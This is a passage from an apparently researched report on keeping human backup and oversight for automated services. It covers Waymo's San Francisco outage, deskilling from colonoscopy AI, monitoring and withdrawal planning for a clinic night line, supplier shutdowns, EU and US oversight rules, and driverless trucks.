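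A small share of the stops did real damage. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (The authority also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which probably counts stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.) City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. An emergency hotline needs its own staff so that people reporting blocked roads don't have to wait behind the same surge of requests as the cars.

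Waymo later blamed the number of requests for help, though outside experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their phone signal. Before Waymo's account came out, Smith suggested that companies may also handle backlogs badly, making delays worse than a shortage of helpers alone would. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stopped in one lane and a helper answers the one at the back first, nothing moves. Waymo has since set up a system for prioritizing problems.

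Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He called it an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. On Waymo's timeline, that would have stopped service at most 55 minutes earlier. In the invented fleet, almost the whole backlog forms within 55 minutes. A limit tied to the number of dark signals could have taken effect hours earlier.

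Waymo has a reasonable answer to part of this. Its cars were coping until 5 pm, and the city's rail services were also cut back, so an early pause would have left passengers with few alternatives. It reports 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, so a pause has safety risks too. But the crashes avoided on other days don't help an ambulance crew, so the regulator should assess the cars' record on ordinary days separately from their worst day.

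The company has made two main changes. An alert now warns staff when requests about dead signals jump, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to ask less often. The second change is more useful than adding agents because it prevents questions, but it covers only dark signals. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when cars would also meet rubble and closed roads. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he thinks regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. He has also suggested disaster drills with city officials.

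Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issue that the new rules needed to address. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption but would not disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has for its fleet. It had given Markey a worldwide total of remote operators two weeks earlier, but the city still does not know how many would be available to San Francisco during another disruption.

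### Shrinking the service before help runs out

A surge limit acts once the queue is growing, but an operator can also cut back service earlier, when it expects helpers to be scarce. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. When they are overloaded, it makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or moves requests to another centre.

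Waymo reduced its fleet before heavy rain on 18 November 2026 and paused service at around 11 am. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Pausing earlier leaves fewer cars to rescue. Five days later, the company stopped rides at 4 am, ahead of a forecast storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

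Pausing a taxi service early in a storm does fairly little harm when the city has asked people to stay at home. Pausing an automated medical line does much more harm if it is a county's only one at night, because people get hurt in storms. Such a line should drop some tasks rather than shut down entirely. It could keep taking calls about chest pain and injuries but stop handling repeat prescriptions and appointments, which would leave the remote nurse free for urgent cases. Staff should write down beforehand what triggers the cuts, which tasks go first and how patients will find out.

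### Reviewing decisions afterwards

Decisions that nobody can check as they happen can still be reviewed later. Tesla told Markey that it audits selected remote sessions every week. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and in 2025 it had an outside body, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance. These reviews cover only the occasions when a car asked for help, so to find silent failures, reviewers need a random sample of all decisions, including those that looked routine.

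The more decisions a person checks each day, the sooner they are likely to find a fault. The hospital program in the event tree makes about 270 decisions a day. If a bad update makes one in 100 of them dangerously wrong, a nurse who checks 20 a day will find an error about once every five days. By then the program will have made about 14 such errors. Checking 100 a day would cut this to about three.

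Reviewers also need a record of the information the system had when it made each decision. In one trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, step counts sometimes arrived late and the algorithm worked from estimates. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, which nobody had saved elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues report that researchers could not reconstruct why the algorithm had made those decisions. The records should also show which version of the software was running.

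Reviewing decisions afterward usually protects only later patients, because it comes too late for the one already harmed. But it can serve as a backup when errors take a long time to cause harm. For example, a pharmacist who checks each day's prescriptions the following morning can correct a wrongly prescribed weekly drug days before it does damage.

### Matching the design to the service

Designers can narrow the choice of oversight by asking how long a failure takes to hurt someone and whether the service can stop without hurting anyone. The table leaves out surge limits and later review because every service that shares helpers needs surge limits and every service needs later review.

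| Time to harm | The service can stop safely | The service cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Safe stop, which an independent monitor can trigger | Automatic default with its own power, which an independent monitor can trigger. Without one, do not deploy |
| Minutes | Safe stop, then remote assistance | Automatic default, then a trained person in the building or next door |
| Hours | Abstention, if a named person confirms receiving the case; remote assistance for the rest | Automatic default, then a lay responder with a clinician on the phone |
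| Days or longer | Abstention, with somebody following up anyone who does not reach care | Automatic default, with a daily check by a person who can still correct the error |

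## Keeping enough human skill for when the system fails

Most ways of overseeing an automated service still rely on a skilled person, such as the doctor who reviews declined cases or the pharmacist who checks yesterday's prescriptions. Automation can erode that skill, because people who know the work practise it less and those hired later may never learn it. Employers then close posts and training places that no longer seem necessary. A doctor who is out of practice might regain their skills within months, but a region that has stopped training doctors needs years to produce one.

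### Experienced doctors and colonoscopy software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured this rate at four Polish centres that installed AI software in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, it turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

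The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found them.

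The fall in detection may reflect a change in patients rather than a loss of skill. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists, doing nearly twice as many examinations as in the earlier period. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it before. A change in patients would lower both the aided and unaided rates, whereas a loss of skill should mostly lower the unaided one. However, the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas.

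The journal has since corrected the paper to restore an omitted variable, according to *The Institutional Window*, a study of liability and human backup (Bauer, 2026). Critics also questioned what the fall means. In a letter about the paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who trust software to spot growths may put more effort into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless unless the software is missing or wrong and nobody has kept up the old skill. Replying to these and other critics, three of the paper's authors described it as hypothesis-generating.

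The closest follow-up found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Mori also worked on the Polish study. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of patients before using the software, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. These figures are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, although the two studies used different measures.

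Both results could still be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, and the experienced ones did their final unaided examinations, on average, about four months after those with AI, so they could have recovered from a short-lived loss of skill by then. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, which is closer to the situation of a service whose system suddenly fails. They also worked unaided on almost half their cases, so if the fall was real, that much practice did not prevent it.

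Wider searches have found little more evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. A three-year study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found no decline in unaided detection, but the experience doctors gained over that time could have hidden a loss. Planners should treat deskilling among experienced staff as a real possibility, though nobody yet knows how large the effect might be.

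### Newcomers who never learn the task

The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of patients before they used the colonoscopy software, 39.5 percent while using it and 36.3 percent afterwards. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the rates before and afterwards were about the same. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with such software did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

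This software points at a spot on a screen, and the trainee still steers the camera and decides what the spot is. A program that delivers a finished answer leaves the trainee less to learn from. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues cite, high school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but after losing the tutor they scored below classmates who had never had it. Inexperienced mammogram readers are no backup for the cases that the AI gets wrong. In a test that Bauer cites, they rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly, but only 19.8 percent when the AI suggested a wrong rating.

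Employers may also stop hiring beginners. Bauer cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. For software developers, the fall was about 20 percent. Those figures do not come from rural clinics, but a clinic that gives its simplest cases to a program leaves trainees without the cases they used to start on.

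### Why an employer would pay for practice

Keeping people in practice slows the work, and the model by Singh and colleagues shows when an employer gains enough from it to justify the delay. The model splits AI progress into capability, which is how good the AI's output is when it works, and reliability, which is how often it works. Suppose an AI works 90 percent of the time and gets 90 percent of tasks right when it does. A worker who gets 60 percent right takes over the rest of the time, so together they get 87 percent right. If the worker's accuracy falls to 40 percent, the total falls only to 85 percent. If the AI is out of action just 1 percent of the time, the same loss of skill lowers the total by a fifth of a percentage point.

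A worker's value as a backup depends on how often the AI fails, not on how capable it is when it works. In the model, a firm whose workers cannot leave provides less practice as the AI becomes more reliable. It gives most of that practice to the least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and are the cheapest to train to a useful standard, and stops once they reach it. The model assumes that every failed task loses the same revenue. But a missed emergency harms the patient far more than it harms the clinic, so a clinic that considers only its own finances will provide too little practice.

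The amount of practice firms give workers changes when workers can leave. The model assumes that all firms pay the same wage for the same skill, which is roughly true of care homes that depend on fees set by the state. Firms that compete for workers by offering work that builds skill favour those who are already nearly as good as the AI, because keeping them involved slows the work least and extra skill raises their future pay most. Under this competition, a more capable AI leads to more practice because workers have more to learn.

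In one of the model's examples, two firms start out identical and hire from the same pool, but only one trains its workers. The firm that trains nobody earns about 4 percent more. A small clinic that trains nurses whom the city hospital then hires is in the same position as the firm that trains, which is a good reason for a region to share the cost of training.

When workers can leave, they can also get the most practice at a middling level of AI reliability. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most from a system that works often enough to teach them something and fails often enough to give them practice. In the example they plot, firms offer the most practice when the AI fails about half the time, which is too often for any clinic to buy it. At failure rates a planner might accept, a more reliable system in that example brings less practice.

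### How much of the work people must do themselves

The same model gives the share of cases that must go through a worker just to keep the worker's skill from falling. Call this share h. The system fails at rate π, people learn at rate φ, and they forget at rate γ. Skill grows in proportion to φπh, because the model assumes that people learn from cases in which the system fails. It fades in proportion to γ(1−h), which represents the cases left to the machine. The two balance when

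h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Bauer, who applies the formula to five occupations, calls the result the reliability paradox. People learn less from a system that fails less often, so they must handle a larger share of the work to stay as good as they were. If people forget at 0.3 times the rate at which they learn, they must handle 50 percent of cases when the system fails 30 percent of the time, 75 percent when it fails 10 percent of the time, and 91 percent when it fails 3 percent of the time, which leaves little point in having the system.

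The ratio of 0.3 is an illustration, and it is lower than any of Bauer's own, which run from 0.6 for auditors to 1.5 for social workers. He concludes that radiologists would have to work on 92 percent of scans to keep their skill. He set the ratios by judgement from published studies, including the disputed Polish one, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the result, which is that as a system becomes more reliable, people need more practice and their employer has less reason to pay for it.

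The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. A nurse who works out her own answer and then sees that the program agrees probably learns something too. Bauer accounts for this by assuming that people learn some fraction as much from a correct case as from a failure. The table applies his adjustment to the ratio of 0.3.

| What a correct case teaches, compared with a failure | System fails 30% of the time | System fails 10% of the time | System fails 3% of the time |
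|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| A tenth as much | 45% | 61% | 70% |
| Half as much | 32% | 35% | 37% |
| As much | 23% | 23% | 23% |

If people learn half as much from a correct case as from a failure, the paradox almost disappears. Bauer suspects the true fraction is small, because the mammogram readers did so badly when the AI misled them. But that test measured whether people resist wrong suggestions, not what they learn from checking correct ones. He considers this fraction the most valuable thing to measure next.

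Silent failures, by contrast, raise the required share, since workers learn nothing from an error that nobody notices. If the system fails 10 percent of the time and workers notice half of the failures, the share rises from 75 to 86 percent.

The formula also ignores the number of cases. A hospital nurse who handles a tenth of 5,000 cases gets more practice than a village nurse who handles all 200 of hers. The method that Bridges and colleagues use for chemical plant operators counts repetitions instead. A contract therefore shouldn't specify 91 percent. But a planner can conclude from the formula that people who back up a system that rarely fails won't get enough practice from its failures, so somebody has to provide it.

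### Supplying practice where staff are few

Drills can expose workers to failures much more often than the system does. If trainers add made-up cases with planted errors until 30 percent of a worker's cases contain an error, the required share in the example falls from 91 to 50 percent. Similarly, airport X-ray software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. A clinic should plant errors only in made-up records, so that no patient's treatment depends on somebody catching them. For a staff of ten, two hours of drills each per month take 240 hours a year, or six weeks of one person's time.

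Staff can also do some real cases without AI. Singh and colleagues note that some institutions require a minimum number of unaided cases before a worker gets access to the AI, or ask workers to commit to a judgement before they see its answer. The second method protects the patient, who gets both opinions. But people may try less hard when they know the AI will check their work. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support.

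Staff should therefore handle some cases entirely unaided, at some risk to patients. After doctors in Poland began using the software, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points lower without it than with it. At that rate, 100 unaided examinations would leave about three more people with an undetected adenoma, although a difference that small could be due to chance. With scans, the program can analyze the image an hour after the doctor has finished, so the patient loses almost nothing.

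Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Small services will struggle with the audits, because an auditor needs about 800 examinations before and 800 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. A clinic can get an answer sooner by testing staff on a fixed set of cases with known answers.

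A clinic with no clinicians has no one to practise emergency skills, so its region must maintain those skills elsewhere. Keeping one doctor on call at all hours takes about five doctors, allowing for leave. If each costs $300,000 a year, the total is $1.5 million, or $30,000 for each of 50 clinics. Doctors who only waited for calls would lose practice themselves, so they should spend their shifts treating patients in a busy hospital, with a colleague ready to take over when a call comes. The hospital would then have a reason to share the cost. This reserve would be little help if the same fault disabled many clinics at once.

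Rotation suits clinics that have staff but few patients. A village nurse may see one severe asthma attack in two years, while a city emergency department may see several in a week. Spending two fortnights a year there would take about 8 percent of her time. If a hospital nurse swaps places with her, the clinic stays open and the hospital gains someone who knows how to run the clinic. The swap works only if both are willing to live away from home, which many people with young children are not.

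Training posts are easy to cut because the loss has no visible effect at first. A region might have 20 doctors, lose two a year, and replace them from a three-year hospital training programme. If it stops taking trainees, it still has 20 doctors for three years, while the existing trainees finish. If it starts again after five years, the next new doctors finish eight years after the cut, when only about ten doctors are left.

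A regional authority can protect training posts by paying for them directly, on condition that trainees handle a set number of cases without AI and that the employer does not convert the posts when budgets are tight. It must also pay for supervisors, who see fewer patients while they teach. If the region can't afford everything, it should keep the training posts first, because it can restart drills quickly but can't make up for missing years of trainees. A service that can afford none of these measures should assume it will have no human backup when the system fails.

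### When automation keeps people in the job

A service also loses skill when people quit, and automation may slow that loss. Suppose a hospital ward with 20 nurses loses six a year, so the average nurse stays a little over three years. If software takes over the paperwork that keeps nurses late and departures fall to four a year, the average stay rises to five years. The ward would then be less skilled overall only if the nurses lost more skill through automation than the ward gained from their added experience.

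American trucking carriers with regular schedules and more nights at home keep far more of their drivers than truckload carriers do. If driverless trucks took the long motorway stretches and people drove the local ends, more drivers could sleep at home. But they would get no practice driving on motorways at night, which they would need if they had to take over a stranded truck. In Japanese care homes, staffing has tended to rise after robots arrived.

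Automation can also make a job worse. If a program takes the easy cases, a nurse may spend the whole shift on difficult ones, and an employer may use the time saved to give each nurse more patients. Singh and colleagues cite surveys in which learning and advancement are among the main reasons people take or leave a job. A post that sends most of its work to the AI may therefore lose its most ambitious staff first.

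Before buying a system, an employer can ask staff which tasks make them want to leave, and compare that list with the tasks they would have to do in an outage. Paperwork will probably appear only on the first list, so the employer can automate it without weakening the backup. Night calls may well appear on both. Automating them could still be worthwhile if the employer uses part of its recruitment savings to keep people able to answer them.

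## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a system that people depend on

Once people rely on an automated service and its skilled staff have left, a mistaken approval is hard to undo. Planners therefore need to arrange testing, monitoring and a withdrawal plan before launch, while they can still refuse to buy the system.

### Trying the system before anyone relies on it

The safest first trial is a silent one, in which the program records its answers to real cases while doctors decide every case without seeing those answers. A clinic without a doctor has to borrow doctors, perhaps by video for eight weeks. When a doctor and the program disagree, another doctor should judge both answers without knowing which came from the program.

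A silent trial also exposes dropped calls and power cuts at the site. It can't show what happens after patients get the advice, such as whether a caller told to go to hospital can find a lift. The borrowed doctors can also test the program by playing difficult callers, such as someone on a bad line describing another person's symptoms.

When the program goes live, it should start with the cases where a wrong answer would take longest to cause harm, because those leave the most time to get help. The night line in the imaginary clinic could begin with repeat prescriptions, which a pharmacist can correct the next morning, and then add rashes and minor injuries. Chest pain would come last, if at all. Before each step, the program should handle an agreed number of reviewed cases with few enough errors, and the backup should answer an unannounced test call in time.

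The clinic should also write down who is responsible for each kind of failure. The supplier could be responsible for faults in the program, the clinic for using it on cases it is not approved for, and the regional authority for any backup it promised. Each night, one named person needs the authority to switch the program off.

A buyer can learn from a supplier's contract how much backup the supplier has kept. Bauer models firms that promise to pay for the harm their errors cause, up to a cap. The promise costs less for a firm whose staff catch more of the AI's failures, so that firm can afford a higher cap. A buyer should therefore ask rival suppliers how high each would go. Very low caps tell the buyer little, because nobody sues over small sums. The buyer also has to prove fault. If buyers succeed only half the time, the supplier must owe twice the loss for them to recover it on average,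 and English and American courts may refuse to enforce such a sum as a penalty. Bauer suggests that suppliers in this position make fault easier to prove by keeping logs and audit trails. Because these results come from a model, a buyer who is offered a high cap should still test the backup.

Remote doctors who check the program also need protection when they overrule it. In September 2026 Governor Newsom of California vetoed a bill to protect clinicians who overrule decision software, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He signed another that leaves professional judgement with the clinician. A clinic can write that protection for overruling the software into its contracts with reviewers.

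Users also need to know that no person is standing by. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, the EU's transparency duties for AI have applied since 2 August 2026 and include telling people that they are dealing with a machine, but this is not enough for someone calling at night. The clinic's line could open by saying that no nurse is listening and end by telling callers which number to ring if they get worse. The clinic should then ask some callers whether they thought a nurse would check the advice, because the message has failed if many did.

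### Finding faults from a distance

With no expert on site, doctors elsewhere can review a random sample of cases, giving their own answer before they see the program's. The sample has to be large to detect a rise in errors reliably. Suppose reviewers normally find one error in 100 cases. A sample of 1,000 should then contain about ten, but chance will sometimes produce 13 or 14, so the clinic sets its alarm at 16. If the program has not changed, the alarm will go off in fewer than one sample in 20. If its error rate has doubled, samples will contain 20 errors on average, and the alarm will go off about 84 percent of the time. At three minutes a case, reviewing the sample takes 50 hours.

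Rarer errors need bigger samples, because reviewers must still expect to find about ten errors in the sample. The hospital program in the event tree makes one dangerous error in 1,000 decisions, so the sample must contain 10,000 cases. The program makes about 270 decisions a day, so collecting the sample takes 37 days if somebody reviews every decision. A nurse who reviews 20 a day can find a tenfold rise within about a week but needs 500 days to detect a doubling. By then the fault will have caused about 135 extra errors.

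Errors that cluster require still more cases. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when four companies' test cars in California dropped out of self-driving mode. At two of the companies, the variance of the monthly counts was two and three times what it would be if the events were independent. After allowing for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change. A clinic whose errors cluster as much as Waymo's would need about 2,000 cases instead of 1,000.

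Planted test cases take less work to check because the clinic already knows the right answers. If the program normally gets ten out of 100 hard cases wrong, those 100 cases detect a doubling of its error rate on hard cases about as well as 1,000 ordinary cases detect a doubling of its overall error rate. The clinic can run the set every night without a reviewer, but it should keep the cases secret from the supplier and replace some of them each month.

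Checking what happened to callers is the fastest way to find the program's worst errors. Each week, somebody matches the night line's records with hospital admissions and deaths, then listens to every call, perhaps only a handful, in which the program reassured a person who was in hospital three days later. This method misses people who died at home or went to a hospital that does not share its records, and some of the callers it finds will have fallen ill after a correct answer. It therefore identifies calls to investigate, but the error rate has to come from the random sample.

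Drift checks can be run without knowing the right answers. They track whether the callers are changing, for example in age or language, and whether the program has started to decline more cases or send fewer people to hospital. A shift is a reason to listen to calls. The planted cases help explain it. If the program still gets them right while outcomes get worse, the patients have probably changed. If it starts getting them wrong, the supplier has probably changed the program.

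### Deciding in advance when to stop

Switching off a county's only service is itself a harmful failure. The pneumonia program from the earlier example detects 90 percent of sick people and gains 0.76 points per person over no service. If a bad update cuts detection to 60 percent, the gain falls to 0.31 points. A clinic with no clinician would lose that remaining gain by switching the program off, so this is worth doing only if detection falls below 39 percent, where the program becomes worse than no service. But if a second program is ready that detects 85 percent and gains 0.69 points, the clinic should change over the same day.

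The clinic therefore needs one limit at which it starts repairs and a much lower one at which it withdraws the system. British financial regulators already require banks to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate such limits for the night line. They cover wrong answers as well as outages, as Shelby recommends.

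| What happens | Limit set in advance | Response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line stops answering | 2 minutes | The phone company diverts calls to a second supplier | Automatic |
| The program reassures a caller in a planted emergency | Once | Every caller with that complaint goes to hospital until the fault is fixed | Automatic |
| Reviewers find errors | 16 in 1,000 calls | Reviewers look for the cause, and the line drops its riskiest tasks | Reviewing doctor |
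| The supplier changes the model without notice | Once | The supplier restores the previous version | Clinic manager |
| People do worse with the line than with no service | Best estimate after urgent review | The line closes, and its number plays a message giving the alternatives | Regional authority |

A planned withdrawal should reverse the order of the launch, so that the most dangerous cases come off the line first and repeat prescriptions last. Withdrawal may take years. In Britain, telecare alarms have relied on an analogue phone network that is closing. The industry announced the closure in 2017 with an end date of 2025 and has since moved the date to 2027, according to the Centre for Care. Yet Which?'s *Major telecare providers putting vulnerable customers at risk during digital landline switchover* reported that some providers were still selling alarms that worked only on analogue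 lines.

### When the supplier leaves

The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people crude artificial vision. More than 350 people received one. Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it beeped and shut down as she changed trains in the New York subway, and she could no longer see the patches of light and dark it had shown her. Slashdot's *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* quotes her account from an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Terry Byland, the only person with an implant in each eye, had helped the company test the technology.

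Second Sight began phasing out its Argus II bionic eye in 2019 and turned to a brain implant. Financial trouble then nearly put it out of business, and in early 2022 it planned to merge with a maker of drug-delivery implants, according to Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds*. Patients could no longer get repairs or upgrades. One of them, Ross Doerr, said the company contacted none of its patients after its difficulties in 2020. He told Science Friday that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise". Jeroen Perk's external processing unit broke in November 2020, leaving him without artificial vision or support, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes*.

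The patients could not move to another supplier, because nobody else made parts for the implants already in their eyes. A clinic that rents software can switch, but it may have much less time to do so. In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of Moxie, a robot for children, especially those with social and emotional difficulties, announced that it was closing and expected every robot to stop working, likely within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Moxie's conversations depended on a language model on remote servers that the company could no longer pay for. An investor had pulled out at short notice, according to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*.

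A clinic's contract should cover both kinds of ending, and changes to the model as well:

- **Notice.** If buying a replacement takes six months and its silent trial takes three, 90 days' notice leaves the county with no service for half a year. The supplier should give at least nine months.
- **Changes to the model.** The supplier announces each new version, lets the clinic run it silently on planted and real cases, and keeps the old version available until the clinic accepts the new one.
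- **Records.** The clinic can export its records and settings at any time in a form that another supplier can load.
- **Money and software.** A third party holds a copy of the software and enough money to run it. If the servers for 50 clinics cost $40,000 a month, six months would cost each clinic $4,800.

The money matters because a promise of continued service may not last. When the robot vacuum maker Neato closed in 2023, its parent company promised at least five years of online support but ended it in late 2025 (Engadget, *Shuttered robot vacuum maker Neato is ending cloud services sooner than planned*).

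Shelby recommends building software so that one model can replace another without rebuilding everything around it. A second supplier helps only if its program runs on a different underlying model and different servers. The clinic should also keep sending that program a few cases in the background, or nobody will know whether it works when the first supplier fails.

### What the law assumes about people

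The EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, resist relying too much on the system, override it, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

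Neither duty requires the overseer to be on site, so a remote doctor with time for the work could fill the role. A service that nobody oversees could not comply. The stop button also fits some services badly, since stopping a county's only night line would be unsafe for its callers.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and national authorities (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Vehicles fall under separate legislation. If a supplier sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date and does not significantly change its design, later units are also exempt. A clinic could therefore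 install a triage program in 2029 that never had to meet the oversight duty.

The United States has no general law of this kind. The *Code of Federal Regulations* requires a physician or other suitable professional to review a private Medicare plan's decision before the plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. Washington State and Georgia passed similar rules for other insurers in 2026 (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). Maine barred mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions, and Delaware barred AI from holding a licence as a doctor or nurse. Texas requires practitioners to review AI-generated records and make the final decision themselves (Avalere Health, *State Oversight of AI in Healthcare*).

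### Whether to waive the rules in shortage areas

Where nobody can be hired, requiring a clinician to review every decision may close the service. Review can also become a formality if one tired doctor has to approve hundreds of answers a day. Supporters of waiving the requirement can point out that US law already relaxes staffing rules for shortages. A state may excuse a nursing home from having licensed nurses at all hours if the home has tried to recruit at the going local wage and the state finds that residents will be safe. A registered nurse or doctor must then answer the home's calls immediately. The home must tell residents about the waiver, and the state reviews it every year, according to FindLaw's copy of the rules from January 2025. Under eCFR's *§ 488.54 Temporary waivers applicable to hospitals*, small rural hospitals can get a similar waiver for up to a year, and regulators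 can withdraw it early.

Opponents can reply that these waivers replace one person with another, since the hospital must still have a registered nurse by day and a licensed practical nurse in charge at other times. The hospital's waiver also covers only a temporary shortage, whereas a county that has sought a doctor for six years has a permanent one, and a waiver there would reduce the pressure to find anybody. Regulators also lack an agreed standard for letting software act alone. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether a sepsis program with 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be good enough and said that nobody knows (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Even routine work can carry hidden risks, which is why Utah's medical licensing board wanted the state to suspend a pilot of automated prescription renewals.

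There is a much stronger case for letting the reviewer work off site than for having no reviewer. A regulator could let a clinician review remotely and apply the nursing-home conditions: proof that the service has tried to recruit at a fair wage, notice to patients and a yearly review. It should also make unannounced calls to check that the clinician answers immediately, as required, because otherwise the clinician could become a backup in name only.

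A night line could limit human review the way the insurance rules do. They require a person only when the answer is a refusal, and the equivalent on a night line is telling a caller that they don't need care. If the program gives 15 callers a night that answer, a remote nurse could listen to all 15 calls in 45 minutes and ring back anyone the program got wrong. Callers with chest pain or trouble breathing can't wait for that review, so the program should send them straight to emergency care.

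## Driverless trucks

Long-haul freight looks the easiest of the four services to run without human backup on the spot, because a truck can stop and its cargo can usually wait. But someone still has to reach the stopped truck, and someone has to do the driver's other jobs.

### Empty cabs and observers

Pittsburgh-based Aurora began hauling freight without drivers between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks PACCAR, which makes the trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed but said this observer would not drive. It later added a route from Fort Worth through El Paso to Phoenix. In 2026 it announced a 200-mile route between Dallas and Oklahoma City, according to Land Line, the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association. In July it launched a second-generation truck, which it had planned to run without an observer. Roush, which builds the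 new truck, aims to be producing 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, puts Aurora's total at 440,000 autonomous miles by June. That figure must exclude most trips with a safety driver, because 34 of the company's trucks covered more than 500,000 miles in the three months to January. It probably includes trips with an observer, who could put out warning triangles or tighten a loose strap. The total is therefore weak evidence of how well a truck with nobody aboard handles problems at the roadside. Aurora had 109 heavy trucks in spring 2026 and expected more than 200 by the end of the year, but neither number is a count of trucks running with nobody aboard.

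Kodiak, a rival, has run trucks with empty cabs on private oilfield roads in West Texas since around the start of 2025. Its driverless highway service had not started by September 2026, when the company reported that its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to operate) was 93 percent complete and that it expected to launch by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026)). A buyer should ask what the remaining 7 percent covers, since the hardest questions may come last. Also in September 2026, Kodiak began carrying produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026)).

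### The rest of the driver's job

Under Aurora's model, driverless trucks run between terminals on the motorway and people drive the local ends. Most of the driver's other work then takes place where staff are on hand. The table lists the remaining work.

| Task | With a driver | With nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the truck before it leaves | The driver walks round it | Trained inspectors at the terminal, under a programme designed by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents roadside inspectors |
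| Secure the load | The driver or the shipper's staff | The shipper's or terminal's staff |
| Recheck the load on the road | The driver, within 50 miles and then at least every 150 miles or three hours, unless the trailer is sealed | Nobody between terminals, so sealed trailers suit these trucks best |
| Notice a smoking brake or a flapping tarpaulin | The driver, in the mirrors or by smell | Sensors, which are sparser on trailers than on the truck |
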